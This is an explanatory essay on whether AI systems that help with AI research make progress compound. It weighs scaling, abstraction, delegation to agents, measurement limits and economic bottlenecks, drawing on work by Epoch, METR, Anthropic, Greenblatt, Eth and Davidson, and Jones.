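# Do scaling and abstraction compound when AI improves AI research? The argument, the evidence and the role of organisational design

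## How AI progress is made, and what compounding would mean

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems to help build better ones. A trained model can write the software for an experiment, monitor a long computation and suggest what to try next, and each improved model can do more of this work than the one before. People disagree about whether this makes progress speed up further progress. Progress might keep accelerating with little outside help, or it might get a temporary boost that fades because the easy improvements run out or because the parts of the job that AI does badly delay everything else. Much of the disagreement is about what goes into AI progress and what "compounding" means, since people use the word for several different patterns of growth.

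### What goes into a better model

The leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the function produces roughly what its makers want. Building a better system takes five inputs, three of which are uses of computing power, or "compute". Training compute produces the model. Experiment compute is used to test ideas, usually on smaller models, before they are tried in a full-sized training run. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they are answering customers or doing research for their maker. The other two inputs are data and research labour, which now comes from AI systems as well as people.

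According to one public estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on inference compute for research, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

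All this effort produces progress in two ways. A company can train with more compute, or its researchers can find a better recipe, meaning better algorithms or data. The usual measure of the recipe is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new recipe gets the same result from half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

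In the simplest sense, scale and discovery reinforce each other because their gains multiply. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it has 400 units, and its researchers have a training recipe that needs only a third as much compute for the same result. The new model should then be about as good as one trained with the old recipe on 1,200 units (400 × 3). Compute rose fourfold and efficiency threefold, so effective compute rose twelvefold. The better recipe would have added the equivalent of 200 units to the original 100, and it adds 800 to the new 400.

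In an essay for the research group Epoch AI (2026), Anson Ho collected estimates of how fast training methods improve. Their error bars span improvements of 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of two to fifty. Most of the estimates are based on a handful of models because companies rarely disclose training compute.

The multiplication also assumes that a better recipe helps equally at every scale. Ho points to experiments that compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much training. Some of the progress credited to new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas that help more as training runs get larger. Better data complicates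 the measurement in another way. An early small model, DistilBERT, was trained on the outputs of a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of its capability for about 3% of the training compute, but the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Ho thinks that data and scale both matter, but is not sure that either alone accounts for the measured speed of progress.

### Abstraction, from machine instructions to research goals

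In the argument about AI research, abstraction means being able to request work simply, without handling its details. Over the decades, computing has become more abstract in this way. A processor follows machine instructions, such as fetching a number from an address, adding it to another, or storing the result. Early programmers wrote these instructions themselves. In a programming language, someone can write one line that asks for the average of a list, and another program translates it into instructions. With a coding model, a researcher can ask in English for a comparison of two models' average scores, and the model writes the code. An agent, which is a model that can run programs and act on the results over many steps, can carry out a whole experiment. It can also take a broader goal, such as finding out why the latest model got worse at arithmetic, and choose the experiments itself.

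The upper rungs are less reliable than the lower ones. Compilers, which translate programming languages into machine instructions, make so few mistakes that hardly anyone checks their output, but agents make many. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A researcher who hands over such a task therefore still has to check the agent's work, and how much effort this saves depends on how hard the work is to check. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, warns that an AI needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work.

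Machine-learning researchers also use "abstraction" to describe the general concepts a model has learned, rather than who does which part of the work. A network trained on many sums might learn to add, and so solve sums it never saw, while a poorer one would only memorise answers. The two senses are connected, since a model with a good grasp of general concepts is probably easier to trust with a broad request. But a company could also give the same model broader requests by equipping it with better tools, without changing the concepts it has learned.

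### Three patterns of growth

A savings account with a fixed interest rate compounds at a constant growth rate. Some claims about AI require only this kind of compounding, but others require much more. The invented figures below show the effective compute of three companies, each starting from 1.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, steady growth | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
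| One-time jump in the growth rate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Growth rate that keeps rising | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 128 | 2,048 |

The company with fast, steady growth is far ahead throughout, but its growth is not accelerating. It multiplies by ten every year, and will still be doing so in a decade if nothing changes. The company with the one-time jump doubles each year for two years and then quadruples every year, perhaps because its researchers got good coding agents. Only the last company keeps accelerating. Its yearly growth factor rises from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, and if nothing stopped it, it would overtake the steady grower in year eight.

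Up to year three, the jump and the continuing acceleration produce identical numbers, so a single bend in a trend line cannot show which is happening. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) describes a METR investigation of the AI company Anthropic in which the line through the company's model scores became about twice as steep around October 2025. On a logarithmic scale, a jump from doubling to quadrupling each year would produce this bend, and so would the first step of a growth rate that keeps rising.

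Even if AI progress accelerates for several years, the acceleration might end. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI helps with some parts of model-building and not others. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use 50 units of resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving what that step uses brings the total from 100 to 75, and halving it again brings it to 62.5, but the total can never fall below 50. Natural ceilings have a similar effect. If a piece of software already runs at half the speed its hardware allows, it can at most double in speed.

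A company could keep raising its growth rate by raising its spending ever faster. The stronger claim is that acceleration could be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency to raise the pace of further gains by more than 1%.

### Automating research is not the same as accelerating it

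In the models that Cunningham and colleagues built, AI that can do all of AI research does not necessarily lead to runaway progress. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" come. Cunningham and colleagues count AI as able to automate research if it makes improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. If a company's AI systems exactly meet this standard and replace its whole research staff, research continues at the same speed. If the systems later become twice as productive but the next improvement takes three times as much work to find, research slows down.

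AI research can also accelerate without being fully automated. People might keep choosing every question and approving every result, while each new model shortens the rest of their work by enough to bring the next model sooner. If the human work took a fixed amount of time, it would eventually limit the pace, but progress could accelerate over several generations of models before then. Even once AI is able to automate research, regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the job.

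The phrase "recursive self-improvement" hides this difference. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, as Cunningham and colleagues note. OpenAI uses it to mean AI accelerating the development of future AI. Recursive self-improvement has begun by OpenAI's definition but not by Favaro and Clark's, and OpenAI itself reports that humans are still central to AI development.

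### Two yardsticks

Telling the growth patterns apart requires a measure that stays useful for years, and most AI tests do not, because models soon score close to full marks. Epoch AI therefore merges 41 standard tests, or benchmarks, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Many models have taken several of the same tests, so Epoch can work out how hard each test is relative to the others, and a model earns a higher score by doing better on harder ones. The score means little by itself, but Epoch publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

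The ECI doesn't measure whether a model does ordinary professional work to an acceptable standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The other yardstick is the time horizon, which Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times paid professionals on most of the tasks, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time and finds the time at which that chance is one half. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people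 do.

A model with a two-hour time horizon can have a chance far from 50% of completing a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

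The time horizon does not cover work that depends on familiarity with a project, collaboration, or quality that a program cannot score. METR's tasks are self-contained, and nearly all involve software, machine learning or computer security. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks.

Both measures are better at ranking models than at showing how far apart they are. One ECI point near 170 may not represent as much real improvement as one point near 130, and going from one hour to two may not be as big a step as going from ten to twenty. This hardly affects which model we judge to be better, but it makes it much harder to tell whether progress is accelerating, because a change in the trend could come from the models or from the scale used to measure them.

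### Three views of the loop

There are three competing views on whether AI progress will compound. The first is that scaling and abstraction reinforce each other, because larger training runs produce models that can take on bigger and vaguer pieces of research, and the resulting discoveries make the next run more valuable. Sceptics reply that each gain makes the next one harder to find, and that whatever AI cannot supply, above all compute, will limit the speed-up. The third view is that organisation matters most, because how a company divides work between people and AI systems, checks the results and allocates compute determines how much of the possible gain it gets.

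## The case that scaling and abstraction reinforce each other

People who expect AI progress to compound describe a loop that starts with computing power, passes through research and comes back to computing power. Different authors supply different parts of it. Put together, the parts make a chain of five steps:

1. A company that uses more training compute gets an abler model.
2. An abler model can do longer tasks, and tasks that people describe less precisely.
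3. Researchers can therefore hand over whole experiments instead of pieces of code, which lets them test many more ideas.
4. Some of those ideas are better training recipes, which raise algorithmic efficiency.
5. Higher algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as more compute, so the next model is abler still and the chain starts again.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on compute grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency roughly triples. Together, these make effective compute grow about elevenfold a year, which they round down to tenfold to be cautious. If AI systems doubled the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, from threefold to sixfold, effective compute would grow about 22-fold a year if the other two rates stayed the same.

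### From Good's machine to the software loop

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected an intelligence explosion. According to extracts from his work on organism.earth, Good thought such a machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many operations at once, and he gave better than even odds that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

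He was wrong about the date, and his reasoning leaves out an assumption it needs. A machine might manage only a small improvement on itself, and its successor a smaller one still. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing assumption the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in the designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes Chalmers and treats the assumption as a question about returns on investment, asking how much extra ability an AI system gains to reinvest when it uses its abilities to improve itself.

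Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron could split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer. Fermi's pile reached an average of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. A few of the neutrons came out late, and without that delay the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a loop therefore depends on both the return from each round and how long the round takes. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that improves by rewriting its own software can reinvest its gains almost at once, while one that needs better chips has to wait for factories.

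In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI systems could do all of AI research and the stock of chips then stopped growing. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished a training run can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that the compute used to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected millions within a few years. They acknowledged that the first automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until better software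 reduced the compute each copy needed. They judged a software-only explosion "at least decently likely", partly because of their estimate of how quickly research gets harder.

By 2026, AI companies were making a version of this argument about themselves. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic expected a model to train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration with a model behind the frontier. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Salvaggio regards recursive self-improvement as a speculative idea that people attach to something narrower, the growing ability of AI systems to write code without supervision. Writing code is a long way from designing a better machine, and the argument relies on rising abstraction to explain how AI systems get from one to the other.

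### How delegation rose at Anthropic

In June 2026 Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro described, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, how the company's staff had been handing over their work to AI in stages. From 2021 to 2023 staff wrote their own code. For the next two years they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted the answers into their files. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files. By mid-2026, agents also ran the code and could pass hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, which Favaro and Clark date "20XX?", agents would build and train models themselves.

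Favaro and Clark compare this with the way a person's job changes with experience. A newcomer at Anthropic might be asked to fix a broken export button. A more experienced colleague gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide which problems the team should work on. In engineering, Anthropic's model Claude has reached the middle level, where people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

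In an example from Favaro and Clark, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little text about the problem, without needing to know where to look. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Favaro and Clark think it would normally take two or three days.

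Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. Favaro and Clark argue that this matters less than it seems, because ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. So even if Claude never learns to pick good problems, they expect "compounding acceleration", because each person can direct far more work than before.

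The reasoning behind that conclusion supports only a one-time speedup. If choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and Claude does the other 95% instantly, the researcher can do at most twenty times as much work. For the acceleration to continue, models would also have to speed up or improve that choice. Favaro and Clark think they might, since models have learned other things that once seemed beyond them, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

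### Why the gains might multiply

Proponents expect scaling and abstraction together to speed up research by more than the sum of their separate gains, because each is worth little without the other. In an invented example, a researcher has eight hours a day to direct agents, and each agent can run one experiment a day. Explaining an experiment step by step takes two hours, so the researcher can direct only four agents. Stating only its goal takes 12 minutes, which leaves time to direct 40, but only a more capable model can work from so little instruction.

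| Experiments a day (invented figures) | Compute for 5 agents | Compute for 40 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 4 | 4 |
| Goals only | 5 | 40 |

If the researcher has 40 agents but must write step-by-step instructions, time runs out after four experiments and 36 agents sit idle. If the researcher gives only goals but has five agents, briefing them all takes less than an hour, and nothing else can start that day. More compute alone adds no experiments and broader requests alone add one, but together they add 36.

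Scaling helps with both gains, which is a reason to expect them to arrive together. Larger training runs produce the models that can work from a goal, and the same chips can then run the agents. Genewein and colleagues point out that many copies of a model can form large organisations of digital workers, although running more copies does not make any one of them more intelligent.

The example is extreme because it assumes that each experiment needs fixed amounts of human attention and compute. A real company could use spare compute for bigger experiments, and a researcher with spare time could plan better ones. The example also weakens the optimists' case, because at 40 experiments a day the company has used up both the researcher's time and the compute, and a further tenfold increase in either one alone would again achieve nothing.

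### The slow corporation

No company yet has hundreds of thousands of AI researchers who think much faster than people, so nobody can observe how much they would speed up AI research. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, with Eli Lifland's help, instead imagined a company with slower researchers. He compared three companies with the same total compute.

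| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | All at the median of a leading AI company | The mix at a leading company that has hired quickly | All on a par with the world's 100 best |
| Chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

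AutomatedCorp is an imagined company whose AI researchers think fifty times as fast as people, so they experience one calendar year as fifty. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves, which makes the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp at least a tenfold speed-up. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big, so it should also bring at least a tenfold speed-up, and his best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be severely hampered but AutomatedCorp would be hardly any faster has to explain why research staff happen to stop mattering at about today's level.

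Greenblatt makes some allowance for the parallelisation penalty, the loss from putting many workers on one problem. AutomatedCorp has fifty times NormalCorp's staff, but he counts this as only about a threefold gain, roughly the same gain he assigns to the fivefold difference between NormalCorp and SlowCorp.

An obvious objection is that companies already balance their spending on researchers and compute, so much more research labour would add little. Similarly, a wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water would not help much. Greenblatt answers that AI research has not stayed near any such balance. The compute it uses grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, and research kept going. Companies also cannot buy much faster or much better employees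 at any price, so nothing ensures that they have as much research labour as they could use. He then imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than we do and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. They could argue that faster and better researchers would add little at their own companies, and our progress would prove them wrong.

Readers raised two objections that he did not fully answer. One commenter noted that compute grew over years, so researchers had time to adapt their methods. SlowCorp, with 625,000 chips per researcher, would flounder with today's methods, but a company that had always worked under those conditions would do better, and it is hard to guess how much better. Another commenter suggested that research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Because those runs grew along with the supply of compute, the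 number of such experiments did not grow ten-million-fold, so the history of AI would not show that research can absorb a huge change in the balance of its inputs. One response was that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller training runs and test its ideas near that scale.

The thought experiment gives a good reason to think that much more and much faster research labour would speed up progress, but the factors of ten and twenty are guesses. Greenblatt accepts that a large initial speed-up could fade if further improvements became hard enough to find, though he doubts it would fade at once. If research became more than twenty times as fast, he would expect at least three years' worth of AI progress in the following year.

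### Where the chain could break

Extra compute might stop producing much more capable models. Favaro and Clark accept that today's exponential trends could flatten, and that a great researcher's judgement might not come from more compute and data. They think this unlikely because every capability they can measure is still rising. Data is another limit. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that AI developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade, and today's models can get worse when they train on model-written text. A shortage of chips or electricity would stop larger training runs.

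Models could also become more capable without becoming reliable enough to work from vague instructions. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. It preferred the best model's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models are getting better at spotting mistakes, but a company that let them choose every step would often replace a good decision with a worse one.

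Even with reliable agents, researchers will not test more ideas if they lack the time to check results or the compute to run experiments. Favaro and Clark report that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and that staff now come up with far more projects than the company can pursue.

More tests might not yield better recipes either. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A company could run thousands of such searches and collect mostly ideas that work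 only in small experiments.

OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the ideas in its models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, those who worked on pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, attributed every core idea in GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, some of them developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said that an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The chain does not strictly need AI systems to have their own ideas, but if they have none, it depends on people having enough good untested ideas.

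Finally, the chain could break at the restart, because large training runs take months, which limits how often a company can use what it has learned. Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became thirty times as efficient, the company could finish the next run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. So far, though, the evidence for an accelerating loop is thin. Wen's (2026) survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, found systems that retain useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at making further changes, but no proof that such improvement reliably accelerates.

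Eth and Davidson use a toy example to show what acceleration would require. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling comes sooner than the last if the number of papers needed keeps growing at the same rate. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The loop speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

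## The case that each gain makes the next one harder

Sceptics doubt that AI research can keep meeting Eth and Davidson's condition for acceleration. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so the remaining ones are harder. And if AI greatly speeds up some parts of research, the parts it cannot speed up will limit overall progress.

### Ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured progress per researcher over time by dividing a field's yearly rate of improvement by its number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and wages. They did this for the American economy as a whole and for computer chips, crop yields, medicine and individual companies. They found ideas getting harder to find "everywhere we look", with research effort rising substantially and progress per researcher falling sharply. For example,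 Moore's law is the doubling about every two years of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. The doublings continued for decades, but sustaining them came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about four decades, the number of researchers grew by roughly 7% a year to keep progress steady.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) describes two explanations economists give for this, with different implications for AI. Under "fishing out", a field has a stock of good ideas and people find the easiest ones first. AI systems doing research would face the same depleted stock. Under the "burden of knowledge", total knowledge keeps growing while a person's capacity to learn does not, so experts become narrower and find it harder to combine distant ideas. An AI system that has read most of what a field has published would suffer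 much less from this. Both explanations predict falling progress per researcher, so we cannot tell from the historical figures alone how much of the slowdown AI would escape.

A loop also does not necessarily stop when ideas get harder to find. If the number of chip researchers grew by 7% a year, each two-year doubling in chip density took only about 15% more research than the last, far short of the 100% at which Eth and Davidson's loop stops accelerating. Chip progress still did not become self-accelerating, because denser chips did not increase the number of people designing chips. More efficient AI software, however, lets the same chips run more AI researchers. A sceptic who argues that the AI loop will fade therefore has to claim that research on AI software gets harder much faster than chip research did.

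That claim has some support. In some of the estimates that Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected, each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last, and in others it takes less than twice as much. Ho thinks the estimates could be wrong in either direction. They assume that software improves threefold a year, which he considers too slow, and correcting this would make a self-sustaining loop look more likely. But they also count progress that may have come from larger training runs as the work of researchers.

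Ho's other evidence is that a few big ideas seem to account for most of the progress. In experiments comparing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, the modern Transformer's advantage comes to more than 20,000-fold if the trend continues up to training runs of 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Most of this came from two changes, the Transformer itself and a later correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on, and the other changes added little. The experiments stopped at a scale 100,000 times smaller, so the figure is a long extrapolation. Still, if two ideas account for most of several years' progress, a company needs more ideas of that size to keep up the pace. Ho grants that AI researchers might find them, or might find a great many small ones, but suspects both are hard: "otherwise, why haven't we found these innovations already?" He puts the chance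 of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a single year at about 15%.

Much progress may not depend on big ideas, however. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared training datasets and network designs released between 2019 and 2026. Data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than design did, and most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects AI systems that are good at machine learning to do it too.

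Even so, such gains might run out. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time boost, which makes sense because a company can remove the bad text only once. They are more hopeful about data for later stages of training, such as the environments in which models learn by trial and error, since AI could help design more of them. They also report a common observation that agents working alone to optimise an algorithm soon reach diminishing returns.

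Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows how a strong feedback loop can still fade. The paper measures capability on a scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the most that the current approach to building AI can reach. In its reference case, the difficulty of further progress at capability *x* is 2/(1 − *x*), which rises from 2 today to 10 at a capability of 0.8. The loop amplifies gains while the boost that AI gives to research exceeds this number. If the boost were constant at 5, acceleration would feed on itself until capability reached 0.6, then fade. A breakthrough could raise the limit and restart the process. Nobody has measured where the limit is, so the result is a reason not to treat a burst of acceleration as permanent, but it can't be used to predict how long one would last.

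Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a similar doubt about how far the loop would run. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed him and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects rapid acceleration, about a "software-only singularity". This is much the same idea as Eth and Davidson's software-only explosion. Erdil said that for the outcome people fear, the loop has to continue "for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out", producing something like ten years of progress in six months. He considers the evidence "not sufficient to give high credence to that" and puts the chance at 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

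### When one part of the work cannot speed up

Suppose now that good ideas stay plentiful, but AI can help with only some of them. The result is a growth spurt, as in the earlier example of two training steps of which AI could improve only one. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for this, in which the steps have efficiencies A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub>. The compute a step needs is the inverse of its efficiency, and the costs of the two steps add up, so overall efficiency A follows from

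1/A = 1/A<sub>1</sub> + 1/A<sub>2</sub>.

If both steps start with an efficiency of 1, the total effort is 2 and A is one half. If AI then makes the second step ten times as efficient while the first stays the same, the total effort falls to 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 and A rises to 0.91. The tenfold gain in one step makes the whole process only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the second step needed no effort, the first would still need 1, so A can at most double.

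This limit holds even if AI's progress on the second step keeps accelerating. In the invented figures below, the second step improves twofold in the first year, fourfold in the next, then eightfold and sixteenfold.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the step AI improves (A<sub>2</sub>) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Overall efficiency (A) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
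| Growth in overall efficiency during the year | | 33% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

The company does very well for two years, and then growth nearly stops, even though the AI is improving the second step faster than ever. At the start, a 1% gain in that step raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. By year three, the same gain raises overall efficiency by less than 0.02%, because the second step now uses hardly any of the compute. Better software still leads to better AI, which in turn improves the software, but each round now adds almost nothing.

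Natural limits can also end a period of rapid growth, but some algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or thousands and may improve as much again, so it matters which ones AI is improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains where they are hard to check, such as designing new networks. If they are right, the first large speed-ups will come in easily checked work and will be weak evidence that the rest of AI research is about to speed up.

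### How much intelligence can buy

Real research has many more than two steps. Benjamin Jones's model covers any number of research tasks in any field. In the model, how much AI speeds up progress depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

The strength of the bottlenecks depends on how the results of separate tasks combine. In a project with two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, AI might raise the output of one task to 1,000. The project's output would then rise to about 500 if it were the ordinary average of the two, but only to about 2 if it were the harmonic average, which gives most weight to the smallest values. Jones uses a number called θ (theta) to cover the range between such cases. The model raises each task's output to the power θ, averages the results, and raises that average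 to the power 1/θ. The ordinary average has θ = 1 and the harmonic average has θ = −1. As θ falls further, the project's output approaches that of its worst task.

Jones sets θ to −1 in his main examples. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found that it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. Those estimates came from differences between the people on research teams, so applying them to machines is a large extrapolation. But Amdahl's law in computing, which gives the speed of a whole system from the speeds of its parts, has the same form because it is also a harmonic average.

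With θ at −1, even perfect machines speed up research only modestly. Jones writes that bottlenecks "can defeat the power of genius". In the United States and other rich countries, about two-thirds of research spending goes to people and one-third to everything else. If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of the non-human work, and the rest still needed microscopes, buildings and the like, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

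AI companies spend a smaller share of their budgets on researchers than the average laboratory does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models, half the share in Jones's example. With a one-third share, and other things equal, infinitely fast machines would make research nine times as fast. But most of the other two-thirds is compute, and better AI would not make chips infinitely fast.

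#### Moving people to the bottleneck

Jones's figures already include the benefit of moving people whom AI frees from one task to the task that is holding everything up, because a laboratory in his model can rearrange its whole budget as machines improve. The speed-up of 2.25 is the product of two equal gains. Making the machines' third of the work instantaneous cuts the research to two-thirds of its former length, a speed-up of 1.5. Moving the machines' third of the budget to human tasks then increases spending on those tasks by half, which gives another speed-up of 1.5. This second gain is large, but it can be made only once.

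Even this assumes that people can move easily between tasks. In Jones's model, every researcher is equally good at every task, and extra money hires people as productive as those already there. But an engineer who no longer has to write code might be poor at choosing research directions, and ten more people choosing directions might mostly get in each other's way.

The same reply works less well in the example with two training steps. If half the staff worked on each step and AI took over the second, the company could move everyone to the first and double the effort there. Overall efficiency would then grow about as fast as people could improve the first step. The company might be permanently faster than before, but no feedback loop would remain to keep it accelerating.

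#### Automating the bottleneck

A stronger reply is that AI will learn to do the bottleneck tasks too. Jones agrees that this is how to escape the limit they impose, and in his model it matters more than making machines better at the tasks they already do. The table shows the largest possible speed-up if AI were infinitely productive at every task it could do, again with θ at −1 and a third of the budget initially going to machines.

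| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | 0% | 25% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible speed-up | 2.25 times | 4 times | 9 times | 56 times | 225 times |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of brilliant AI systems working at once. In Jones's example, these systems could not make research ten times as fast until they could do slightly more than half of the tasks that people do now. Past that point, they could reach the same speed-up with much lower productivity. If AI took over 80% of the human tasks, it would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's research machines.

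These are the speed-ups when the new AI first arrives. Jones expects the effect on growth to shrink afterwards in most fields, because faster research also uses up ideas faster. The two objections reinforce each other, because a company that got past its bottlenecks would reach the harder ideas sooner.

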